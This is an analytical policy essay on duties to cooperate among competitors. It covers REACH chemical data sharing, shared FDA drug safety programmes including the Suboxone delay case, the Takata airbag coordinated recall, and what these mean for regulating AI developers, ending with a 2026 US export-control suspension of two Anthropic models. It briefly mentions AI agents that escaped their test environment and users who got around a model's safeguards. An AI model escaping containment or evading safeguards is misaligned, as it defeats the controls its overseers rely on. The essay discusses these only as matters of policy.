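The lead registrant can also overcharge, because it keeps the accounts. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* lists the usual complaints in the first 25 REACH disputes that ECHA published, including vague cost breakdowns, prices that ignored tonnage, and unjustified annual increases. At 10 per cent a year, C's €100,000 would become about €161,000 after five years, although the tests had not become more expensive.

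### What ECHA does when talks fail

A company that cannot get the data on fair terms can file a dispute with ECHA for free, along with a record of the negotiations. ECHA then asks the data owner for its evidence. The owner gains nothing by ignoring this request, because ECHA decides on the claimant's evidence alone if the owner misses the deadline.

ECHA compares how hard each side tried to reach an agreement, but it does not set a price. If the claimant made every effort and the owner did not, ECHA can give the claimant permission to refer to the studies. The claimant must still pay a share of the cost, which the owner can recover in a national court. Defining "every effort" has been difficult, but in practice ECHA looks for a constructive attitude and a real intention to reach an agreement. Companies can still settle afterwards, and in one decision letter ECHA (2017) strongly encouraged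 both sides to do so.

One dispute, involving a group of Dutch and Italian importers of the dye Acid Orange 7, was over whether the lead registrant had negotiated the cost of its data openly and fairly. ECHA's Board of Appeal rejected every argument from the lead registrant and the company managing the forum. The law firm Burges Salmon's commentary *What is fair in the context of data and cost sharing* predicted that the ruling might encourage other companies to bring disputes.

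The latest five decisions in ECHA's list up to January 2024 also all favoured the company seeking data, and ECHA recorded delay as an issue in three of them. But companies probably bring only their strongest cases, and a small importer may overpay rather than spend months assembling evidence.

Appeals are slow. ECHA's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2020) settled the Belgian company Oxiteno's appeal against an ECHA decision of July 2018 in September 2020, almost 26 months later. An appeal normally suspends ECHA's decision, so an owner that appeals can keep a newcomer waiting even if the appeal fails.

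### Many registrations, many gaps

Companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for about 21,500 substances by May 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already on the market. That is about four registrations per substance, a large amount of cooperation between competitors for a system only ten years old.

The quality of the data was worse. In 2018 ECHA found important safety information missing from nearly three-quarters of the dossiers it checked in depth. It had chosen many of them because it suspected gaps, so the proportion across all dossiers was probably lower. Still, the EU responded in 2020 by requiring ECHA to check at least 20 per cent of dossiers, up from 5 per cent.

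Sharing can make this problem worse, because a mistake in a joint dossier affects every company that relies on it. A competitor who notices a missing test also has little reason to complain, since it would have to help pay for it. ECHA can make companies share existing studies, but it has to read the dossiers to find out whether those studies are any good.

The EU has since begun to pool data among public bodies too. In November 2025 it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2025), which sets up a common platform for data on chemicals.

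### Shared safety programmes for dangerous medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some dangerous medicines on the market only with special precautions. Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects, so patients and doctors must follow strict rules to prevent exposure during pregnancy. Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, can destroy white blood cells, so patients needed regular blood tests, and its early safety programme had the slogan "No Blood, No Drug".

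The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) describes how Congress made such programmes compulsory. Until 2007 the FDA could recommend a programme. That year's drug safety amendments allowed it to require one, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). In the strictest programmes, only certified doctors can prescribe the drug, or only certified pharmacies can dispense it.

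A company that makes a generic copy doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials, but it does have to show, among other things, that its product contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in the same way. If the brand-name drug had one of the strict safety programmes, the 2007 law also required the two companies to use "a single, shared system" (GovInfo). With a shared system, a pharmacy has to enrol only once, however many companies make the drug.

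The FDA first told the generic company to contact the brand owner. It then hosted a first meeting, and the companies formed a working group that reported to the agency every two weeks. They had to settle who paid for what, who ran the programme, how to report side effects, and who was liable if something went wrong.

Sometimes the brand owner held patents on the safety programme. Celgene, which sold thalidomide, had patented its method of keeping the drug away from patients it could harm. A generic company might therefore need a licence from its competitor to comply with a safety rule.

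The law prohibited brand owners from using these safety requirements to block or delay a generic drug, but it set no deadline for agreement. The brand owner could keep selling during negotiations that kept the generic company off the market. The FDA could waive the sharing requirement if the burden of sharing outweighed the benefit, or if the generic company had tried and failed to get a licence. But it regarded waivers as a last resort and had granted only three by March 2018.

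A brand owner might do better to refuse to help a generic company, even if the generic company offered all its expected profit in return. Brand owners typically lose at least 80 per cent of their sales soon after generic competition begins. Because generics sell for much less, the brand owner usually loses more profit than the generic company gains.

Shared programmes worked better when companies had less to gain from delay. Many makers of long-acting opioid painkillers were already selling their drugs when the FDA told them in February 2009 that they would need a safety programme, so holding up the talks would not have kept those competitors off the market. The FDA approved a shared programme covering brand-name and generic products in July 2012, more than three years later.

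### How Suboxone's maker used the talks

Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, later renamed Indivior, made Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. Its exclusive right to sell Suboxone tablets ended on 8 October 2009, and generic companies applied to sell copies that year. In September 2010 Reckitt introduced a film that patients dissolve under the tongue. Pharmacists could not substitute a generic tablet when a doctor prescribed the film, so Reckitt was likely to keep patients who switched to the film before the generics arrived.

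In 2016, 35 states and the District of Columbia sued Reckitt, and their version of events is in the *Complaint* from the Virginia Attorney General's Office. On 6 January 2012 the FDA ordered Reckitt to work with a group of eight generic companies on a shared programme. According to the states, Reckitt never openly refused but stalled while pretending to cooperate. In August the FDA granted a waiver, and the generic companies submitted a programme without Reckitt. The states argue that the companies would have finished by 6 May if Reckitt had cooperated.

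Reckitt then told the FDA that it would withdraw its tablets because of the danger to children who found them. On 25 September it petitioned the FDA not to approve generic tablets without extra safety measures, including child-resistant packaging for each dose. Less than a month earlier, it had told the FDA that its existing safety programme was successful and needed no changes. The states say that Reckitt had not raised these concerns in the talks, and that it used what it learned there to write the petition and time it to cause the most delay.

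The FDA took the full 150 days it had to respond to Reckitt's petition, and rejected it on 22 February 2013. Generic tablets went on sale on 6 March, by which time 85 per cent of Suboxone prescriptions were for the film.

Reckitt had some evidence for its safety argument. A study it submitted found that young children's rate of accidental exposure was 7.8 times as high for tablets like Suboxone as for the film. In its reply, attached to the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order* (2014), the FDA agreed that accidents seemed to be falling but could not tell whether packaging was the reason, because new warnings and safety rules had come in at about the same time. The FDA also wrote that the timing of Reckitt's decision to withdraw the tablets "cannot be ignored".

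The states themselves attribute about three months of delay to the stalled talks, which is only a small part of the three years and five months between the end of Reckitt's exclusive right and the first generic sales. But the delay was valuable to Reckitt because the film's share of prescriptions was still growing, from just over 70 per cent in mid-2012, and each extra month let Reckitt move more patients to it.

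The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, began demanding documents in June 2013. Reckitt withheld about 37,000 as confidential communications with lawyers, later released about 13,000, and was still disputing others in August 2014. In 2019, six years after generic tablets went on sale, its former parent company agreed to pay $50 million, according to the case summary in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff, v. Reckitt Benckiser Group PLC, Defendant*, while denying wrongdoing.

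### The brand owners' reasons

Companies that resisted sharing had some reasonable concerns. A brand owner knows its drug's dangers well, and may doubt that a new company will control them as carefully. If a patient is harmed under a shared programme, a court may have to decide which company was responsible, and the richest is an attractive target for a lawsuit. Peter Safir, a lawyer who spoke for brand-name companies at a Senate hearing in 2016, said the talks took time because they dealt with serious safety problems and a complex health system.

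Brand owners gave similar reasons for refusing to sell samples, which generic companies need for testing. Amneal, a generic manufacturer, asked for samples of one drug in December 2013. By June 2016 it had a supply agreement but still no samples. The FDA could tell a brand owner in writing that a generic company's safety precautions were good enough, but it could not order the owner to sell.

It is unclear how much this cost. A 2014 study estimated that misused safety programmes and other limits on distribution cost $5.4 billion a year, but the generic drug industry's trade association sponsored the study, and the figure includes far more than stalled talks.

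In 2018 the FDA tried to fix the problem with guidance. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had called the single-system rule a possible obstacle to generic drugs, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Regarding Waiver of Single Shared System REMS Requirement* (2018). The FDA now expected talks to take no more than five months and suggested that it might grant a waiver on its own initiative if they dragged on, Pink Sheet's *Shared REMS* reported. But it would not arbitrate the companies' disputes, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Issues 2 Draft Guidance Documents on REMS Programs*.

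### The CREATES Act

Congress went further in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, short for Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples. A generic company can now share the brand owner's programme or set up its own, which can use different methods but must achieve the same level of safety. The FDA can still require a single shared programme if no separate one would be safe enough. It can also require a generic company to open its separate programme to other companies copying the same drug.

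The Act also lets a generic company sue if the brand owner doesn't supply samples on commercially reasonable terms within a set period, usually 31 days. For drugs with strict safety programmes, the generic company first needs FDA authorisation. A court can order the brand owner to sell the samples and, if it had no good excuse, to pay up to the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay. The Act addresses the brand owners' argument about liability by protecting them from claims that arise when a generic company fails to handle the samples safely.

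The separate route weakens the brand owner's bargaining position. Suppose, with invented figures, that entering the market is worth $60 million to a generic company and running its own programme would cost $5 million. Under the old rule, the brand owner could deny it the whole $60 million by refusing to agree, whereas a refusal now costs it at most $5 million. Nobody has to prove that the brand owner negotiated in bad faith.

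The drawback is that pharmacies and doctors may have to deal with several programmes for the same drug, and the extra work could lead to mistakes or discourage some doctors from prescribing it. Single shared programmes can also cause problems. In December 2021 the one for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, moved to a new website, and many patients could not get their medicine because they or their pharmacists were locked out.

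### Designing a duty to cooperate

The main differences between the European and American rules are in what happens when a company stalls.

| | REACH | US drug rule, 2007–2019 | US drug rule since 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | One month to prove a study's cost, two weeks to give access after payment | None in the statute | Usually 31 days to supply samples |
| Price | A share of the proven cost | Left to the companies | Commercially reasonable terms for samples |
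| Who decides disputes | ECHA, then its Board of Appeal | Nobody; the FDA only hosted and helped the talks | A federal court, for samples |
| Way forward without the other company | Permission to refer to the study | A rare waiver | A separate programme that is equally safe |

A duty to cooperate needs all four. The way forward is probably the most important because it takes away the unwilling company's veto. The Suboxone talks ended only when the FDA provided a way forward. But it works badly without a price rule, because if newcomers could use studies for free, every company would wait for another to pay for the next one. A tribunal also needs its own deadline, since a two-year appeal can help an unwilling company as much as two years of talks. One improvement would be to let the newcomer go ahead during an appeal if it pays the disputed amount into a neutral account.

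### What AI developers could share

The closest AI equivalent of a chemical study is a safety evaluation, such as a test of whether a model helps users make a biological weapon. A toxicity study of one company's solvent also applies to a competitor's if the two are chemically the same, whereas a test of Anthropic's model does not show that Google's is safe. Results would transfer best between companies that offer the same openly available model, though a company that trains the model further may need to test it again.

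Evaluation methods are easier to reuse than results. Developers could share test questions, simulated environments and ways of grading answers, and split the cost as chemical companies do. REACH requires long-term animal tests only from large producers, and a regulator could likewise require the most expensive evaluations only for frontier models. However, a test becomes less useful if its questions end up in a model's training data. An independent evaluator could avoid this by keeping the questions secret and running the test on every developer's models.

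Incident findings are probably the best safety work to make companies share. Any company that tests AI agents could learn from how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. The price rule could also be simpler than the one for chemicals. A developer has to investigate a serious incident anyway, so it may be reasonable to give competitors the findings for free. The authority would still have to check that the findings were complete, since the gaps in REACH dossiers suggest that companies may submit as little as they can.

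Model weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and most training methods are more like a chemical company's manufacturing process, which REACH does not make it share with competitors, than like test data. Release dates and plans for buying computer chips resemble the production and sales figures that registrants should not exchange under REACH. Some safety techniques are harder to classify. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make the model a better product, so the method's owner would have a stronger case for keeping it secret or charging more for it than it cost to develop.

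In the Suboxone case, Reckitt, the established seller, used delay to keep newcomers out. Among AI companies, one that had fallen behind could also use delay to hold back the leaders. If a law prevented any frontier developer from releasing a model until all of them had agreed on a common test, a company that was six months behind could keep raising objections, some of which might be correct, while it caught up. The authority would need to set a date after which it chose the test itself. It would also need to let a developer use an equally demanding test from an independent evaluator if a competitor refused to license the standard one.

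## The Takata airbag recall: a regulator coordinates rival carmakers

The chemical and drug rules left competitors to negotiate with one another, with an agency playing a secondary role. In November 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, intervened more directly by putting twelve competing carmakers on one repair timetable.

Takata, a Japanese supplier, filled airbag inflators with an ammonium nitrate propellant that degrades over years of heat and humidity. The degraded propellant can burn so fast that the metal canister bursts and fires fragments into the car. These inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured hundreds, according to The Independent's *Urgent ‘do not drive’ warning issued to owners of 225,000 older vehicles*.

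### Seven years of partial recalls

Honda began the first recall in November 2008, when the suspected cause was a faulty press at one Takata factory. It widened the recall several times by 2011, partly because Takata's records had discrepancies and its explanations kept changing. In 2013, five carmakers issued recalls based on two other manufacturing faults. Each theory implied that only certain batches were dangerous.

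Then people began reporting ruptures in cars that no recall covered. By May 2014 NHTSA knew of six, all in Florida and Puerto Rico. Carmakers first made repairs in hot, humid places. In November NHTSA demanded that five carmakers extend their driver-side repairs to the whole country. It also told Takata to file a formal defect report, and Takata refused.

Takata's refusal mattered because a supplier's defect report obliges every affected carmaker to recall its cars, as NHTSA explained in a later decision. Takata gave in on 18 May 2015 and filed four defect reports. By late June, all twelve carmakers then affected had filed their own.

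NHTSA was also slow. The inspector general of its parent body, the Department of Transportation, later found that NHTSA's "minimal action" on low repair rates may have held back the recalls between 2008 and 2015, according to Claims Journal's *Gov’t Report Accuses NHTSA of Inadequate Recall Monitoring* (2018).

### The settlement with Takata

On 3 November 2015 Takata accepted a consent order, a settlement that the regulator can enforce. NHTSA's *Consent Order* found that Takata had reported the defect late, had several times produced test reports with "selective, incomplete, or inaccurate data", and had failed to correct inaccurate information, including some from a January 2012 presentation to the agency. Takata admitted that it had reported the defect late and had been slow to explain some documents, but the order contains no admission about the test data.

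Takata was fined $200 million but had to pay only $70 million outright, in six instalments ending in October 2020. It would owe another $60 million if it missed deadlines for phasing out the riskiest inflators, and up to $70 million if it signed new contracts for ammonium nitrate inflators or if undisclosed violations emerged. The law at the time capped fines at $35 million for a related series of violations, so NHTSA probably got more by settling than it could easily have won in court. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, so it might not have been able to pay a much larger fine.

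The order also put the burden of proof on Takata. The company had until the end of 2018 to show that its inflators without a drying agent were safe, and until the end of 2019 for those with one. If it failed, NHTSA could order it to file the reports that would trigger recalls. When a company bears the burden of proof, a regulator that can't trust its data doesn't have to prove the data wrong.

### Too few parts, and unequal risk

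By November 2015 the recalls covered about 19 million vehicles and 23 million inflators. Takata expected to make nearly 850,000 replacement inflators a month. At that rate it would have needed 27 months to replace all the recalled inflators, even if it sent none to other countries.

Three of Takata's competitors, Autoliv, Daicel and ZF TRW, could also make inflators. In October 2015 they were due to supply 1.9 million of the 2.8 million inflators Takata needed for that month's repair kits worldwide. But an inflator has to fit a particular airbag and car, and designing and testing a new one can take several months or more.

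The danger also varied widely from car to car. Older inflators were more likely to burst, especially after years in a humid climate, and a burst on the driver's side was more likely to kill.

Suppose one carmaker has 100,000 newer cars in Minnesota, another has 100,000 old ones in Florida, and there are only 100,000 parts that fit both. If the first carmaker orders sooner, it gets the parts, and the Florida drivers, who are in the most danger, have to wait. This can happen without either company acting unreasonably. Carmakers obtained and distributed parts on their own until NHTSA stepped in, according to Krisher, a reporter for the Associated Press.

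### How the order worked

NHTSA's power came from the TREAD Act of 2000, in a provision now at 49 U.S.C. 30120(c)(3). It allows the agency to speed up a recall if it makes three findings, which NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015) sets out:

- People risk death or serious injury if repairs don't go faster.
- Carmakers can reasonably go faster by finding more parts or using more repair shops.
- They are unlikely to finish within a reasonable time otherwise.

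NHTSA spent five months gathering evidence for these findings. It asked Takata and its competitors how much they could produce, asked carmakers how many parts they needed, and published the answers. In September 2015 it brought the carmakers together for two days to work out which cars were most dangerous. Each company then ranked its own vehicles, and NHTSA checked the rankings.

NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015) turned those rankings into four groups with deadlines:

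| Group | Typical vehicles | Enough parts by | Target for finishing repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model year 2008 or older, with time in a humid region and a recalled driver's inflator | March 2016 | December 2017 |
| 2 | Other vehicles with a recalled driver's inflator, and some with riskier passenger inflators | September 2016 | December 2017 |
| 3 | Mostly newer vehicles with only a passenger inflator to replace | December 2016 | December 2017 |
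| 4 | Vehicles with a temporary replacement on the driver's side | None set | December 2019 |

The fourth group existed because some carmakers were replacing old Takata inflators with new ones of the same defective type. The propellant takes years to degrade, so a new inflator was much safer than an old one and gave the carmaker time to find a permanent replacement.

NHTSA told each carmaker to find enough parts for its most dangerous cars first, rather than dividing the parts among the companies itself. It made clear that Takata alone could not supply enough. This was simpler than rationing and encouraged carmakers to sign up new suppliers, but it only partly solved the problem in the Minnesota and Florida example. A carmaker with few high-risk cars could still buy early and leave less for a competitor with many.

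The order did not give the carmakers an antitrust exemption either, and it barred them from doing anything that antitrust law prohibited. They could mostly comply by sending their plans to NHTSA, without making agreements with one another about parts.

### The independent monitor

The consent order also created an independent monitor, who oversaw both Takata and the carmakers' recalls. NHTSA chose John Buretta, who began a five-year term in December 2015. Takata paid for the monitor, but NHTSA supervised him, and he had to report to the agency at least every four months. He could read Takata's internal documents in the United States, except legally privileged ones, and interview its staff there. Employees could contact him anonymously.

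Takata had to adopt the monitor's recommendations unless NHTSA excused it. The carmakers had to cooperate with the monitor but had more freedom to ignore its advice, and several did. In the *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016), NHTSA complained that some companies had withheld information from the monitor, submitted inadequate plans for reaching owners, or told customers that the recall was not serious. Some had told NHTSA that they had enough parts while the agency's public lookup tool still showed none available.

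The amendment, signed in December 2016, gave carmakers less room for this. An officer of each company had to swear to the number of parts it held, and the lookup tool had to match that number within 24 hours. A company that expected to run short had to ask for more time at least 45 days in advance and explain what it had done to find parts. Carmakers also had to cover the monitor's recommendations in their plans for reaching owners and report their progress every quarter.

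By then the programme had grown to cover 19 carmakers and about 61 million inflators, including those scheduled for later recalls, in twelve priority groups. For the newer groups, each carmaker had to aim to repair 15 per cent of its vehicles in the first three months, 60 per cent within a year and all of them within two and a half years.

NHTSA could amend the order without the companies' consent, and it used this power both to tighten and to relax deadlines. It gave BMW more time in March 2016, and did the same for GM, Ford and Daimler Vans that September. According to NHTSA's amendment for those three companies, GM had been struggling to validate a replacement part.

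### How many cars were repaired

None of the twelve original carmakers met the December 2017 target. More than seven million of nearly 20 million inflators were still in place, according to The Drive's *Automakers Miss Deadline to Repair Faulty Takata Airbags*. NHTSA asked each company to meet and discuss how it would catch up. This response was milder than the shutdown at Peach Bottom, but shutting down a carmaker would not have gotten the inflators replaced.

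The overall repair rate kept rising even as new recalls added vehicles. Krisher put it at 43 per cent in November 2017. The figures in Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018) put it at about 67 per cent of 50 million inflators at the end of 2018. Axios (2020) reported about 72 per cent of 56 million in January 2020, and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reported about 75 per cent of 67 million a year later. The 67 million included about six million GM vehicles whose repairs had not started.

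Whether this is a good result depends on the comparison. Krisher wrote that carmakers normally repair 75 per cent of vehicles within 18 months. But many Takata cars were old, and owners of old cars respond less often to recalls. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) found that Takata completion rates after 18 months were 120 to 200 per cent higher than those of other recalls of vehicles of similar age. Ordinary recalls of older vehicles tended to stall at around 60 per cent, whereas the first ten Takata groups had reached 79 per cent by December 2020.

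Buretta was partly judging the monitor's own work, and the totals include some unrepaired vehicles, such as scrapped ones. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain without the extra effort. Carmakers had mostly relied on occasional letters in English. By 2020 they were contacting owners at least monthly by post, email and phone, and many offered loan cars or repairs at the owner's home.

The main constraint on repairs was at first the supply of parts and later the difficulty of finding owners. Once more than 60 per cent of the vehicles in a recall had been repaired, registration records were wrong for about half of the rest. Even a correct address might not be enough. Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord recalled in 2011, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). The car was never repaired and was later in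 a fatal crash.

Some carmakers also argued that their cars did not need repairs. American law lets a company ask for an exemption if a defect has no real consequence for safety. NHTSA rejected GM's request in November 2020, which added 5.9 million vehicles to the recall. In January 2021 it rejected requests from Ford, for 2.7 million vehicles, and Mazda, for about 5,800.

CARFAX's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026) reported that more than five million vehicles still had defective Takata airbags in February 2026. ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads* reported that on 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for victims, urged the states to refuse to renew a car's registration until its owner gets the repair. That would put pressure on owners, who are not bound by an order to carmakers.

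### Could the same approach work for AI models?

NHTSA could coordinate the carmakers because it knew which part was dangerous, the industry could make a safer replacement, and Congress had already passed a law that let the agency speed up recalls. A flaw in several AI models might meet none of these conditions.

NHTSA was able to issue the order without knowing the cause of the defect. In 2015 it had a list of suspect inflator types and a clear pattern of which ones burst, but Takata, the agency's contractors and a testing coalition of ten carmakers had all failed to find a definite cause. NHTSA concluded only in 2016 that the cause was age, moisture and changes in temperature.

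The closest AI equivalent would be a flawed model that one developer had supplied to many other companies for use in their products. The developer would have a list of these customers, and a law could require them all to act once the developer admitted the flaw. A flaw that rival developers had each introduced by using similar training methods would be harder to deal with, because no supplier could report it on everyone's behalf and each developer could argue that its own model was different.

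Testing might not settle that argument. In December 2015 an inflator killed the driver of a 2006 Ford Ranger in South Carolina. Ford had not recalled the driver-side inflators because none of that type had burst in a testing programme that included 1,900 tests on parts from humid regions. Even if all 1,900 had been of that type, a defect that bursts one inflator in 630 would have had about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing. An AI model used by millions of people could fail far less often than that and still do a lot of harm. Takata's record also suggests that an authority should have its own evaluators run some of the tests instead of relying on the developer's results.

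The biggest difference is probably that a flaw in an AI model may have no known fix. A mechanic can remove an inflator, but a developer may not know which part of the training produced a bad behaviour, and further training might hide it without removing it. NHTSA's power applies only if faster repairs are reasonably achievable, so a similar power would be of little use against a flaw that nobody could repair. An AI authority would need the power to restrict or suspend the models in the meantime, and the bills before Congress cover emergency orders against AI models, among other subjects. The authority could still borrow the recall's priority groups, for instance by restricting models that control other computer systems before ordinary chatbots.

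An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, whereas carmakers have to send owners repeated reminders. The developer can't do this if anyone can download the model's weights. Downloaded copies are harder to recall than old cars because they have no registration numbers and their owners can make more of them.

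## Existing US powers used on AI developers

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw AI models from every customer at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law, which exists mainly to keep American technology away from hostile countries, and Anthropic switched both off that evening. Officials used export law because Congress had passed no law for this situation. At other times they have relied on a voluntary review scheme, emergency powers over industry that date from 1950, and consumer protection law.

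### The order to Anthropic

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable to the public with strict limits on help with hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer limits, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that, before Fable's launch, it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total to test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

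Three days after the launch, the government reversed its position. Demir (2026), summarising a report by Axios, wrote that officials called Anthropic at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

In wording quoted by Business Standard, Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence, until further notice, to give either model to any "foreign person" in any country, including the United States. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

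The order restricted foreigners' access, but American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, however, so it cut off all its customers worldwide.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. The source in Demir's account said the company had immediately tried to find out what the threat was so it could fix it. Both accounts could be true, since 90 minutes is very little time to fix a problem that nobody has described.

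Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, which helped reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, including government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable, the weaker version, stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

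### What the government got in return

In the withdrawal letter, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes, Lutnick listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- find and deal with security risks in the two models without waiting for someone else to report them
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

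Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

Anthropic described its side of the bargain in more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When a new model goes well beyond existing ones in an area that matters for national security, the government will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's staff will work alongside the government's testers. The company promised to report serious misuse quickly, set up teams for joint research with the government, and give it computing power for testing. Anthropic also tightened Fable's safeguards, which made the model refuse more harmless requests from programmers.

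Anthropic had already been letting the government test its models before release for nearly two years. The government could now punish the company for stopping, and the promises now extended to models that did not exist yet.

The order also led to some voluntary cooperation between developers. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is. A failure would score higher if it gave an attacker much more ability than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Anthropic argued that governments have no agreed standard for when to act without such a scale.

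Sacks openly described how the pressure worked. In a post quoted by InfoQ (2026), he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that "the export control is lifted, and Fable goes back into general release". The NRC had applied similar pressure at Peach Bottom in 1987, when it shut the reactor and made its restart depend on better management. But the NRC licensed the plant and published its reasons, whereas Lutnick sent a confidential letter, so other developers could not tell what they had to do to avoid one.

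Prior cooperation did not protect Anthropic either. If a company submits a model for testing, gets approval and still has to withdraw it three days later, it has less reason to submit the next one. The government can make up for that by threatening more orders, but then companies will cooperate only as long as they believe the threat.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Commerce Department's regulations under it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Commerce has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the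 world was unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One restricts exports that would help military intelligence agencies in specified countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the 2018 Act itself, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

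The harder problem is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, but the model weights stay on servers the user cannot access directly. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce therefore needed to treat answering a question as a release of the model.

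The Harvard essay gives several reasons to doubt this. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. And the regulations exempt software that the public can obtain freely, an exemption that might cover a model anyone can sign up to use.

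Commerce's best reply is probably that someone can distill a model, by asking it an enormous number of questions and using the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But a programmer can also work backwards from finished software to something like its source code, and the regulations do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of copying more strictly for a model.

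Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes another argument Commerce could make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers could fit that definition, and a user clearly receives them. But this argument would justify controlling only the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Fable's safeguards could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

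In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. This suggests the House thought existing law had a gap, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Still, the case against Commerce looks stronger than the case for it, at least for ordinary users. Commerce has a good argument about Anthropic employees who can handle the weights directly, although barring them would have kept some of the people best able to fix the model away from it.

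A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The 2018 Act also exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it. A power of doubtful legality can be very effective if challenging it is riskier than complying, and Anthropic had good reasons to comply whether or not the order was legal. Violating export controls can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and the company had recently filed to sell shares to the public. A lawsuit could also easily have lasted longer than the talks, which took 18 days.

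### The case for the order and against it

Officials had more than one concern. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, but did not explain how. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports that the government had learned that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos might have ties to China. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had separately warned that people could get around Fable's safeguards, as had the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service.

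An official who believes a public model can help hostile states break into American systems has a strong reason to act before checking. The government can restore access within a day but may not be able to undo an attack on a power grid. Commerce could also point out that the episode lasted less than three weeks.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, and that the results were minor and could be produced with other public models. It argued that no developer could make safeguards that nobody would ever get around, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set a clear, fair process based on technical facts.

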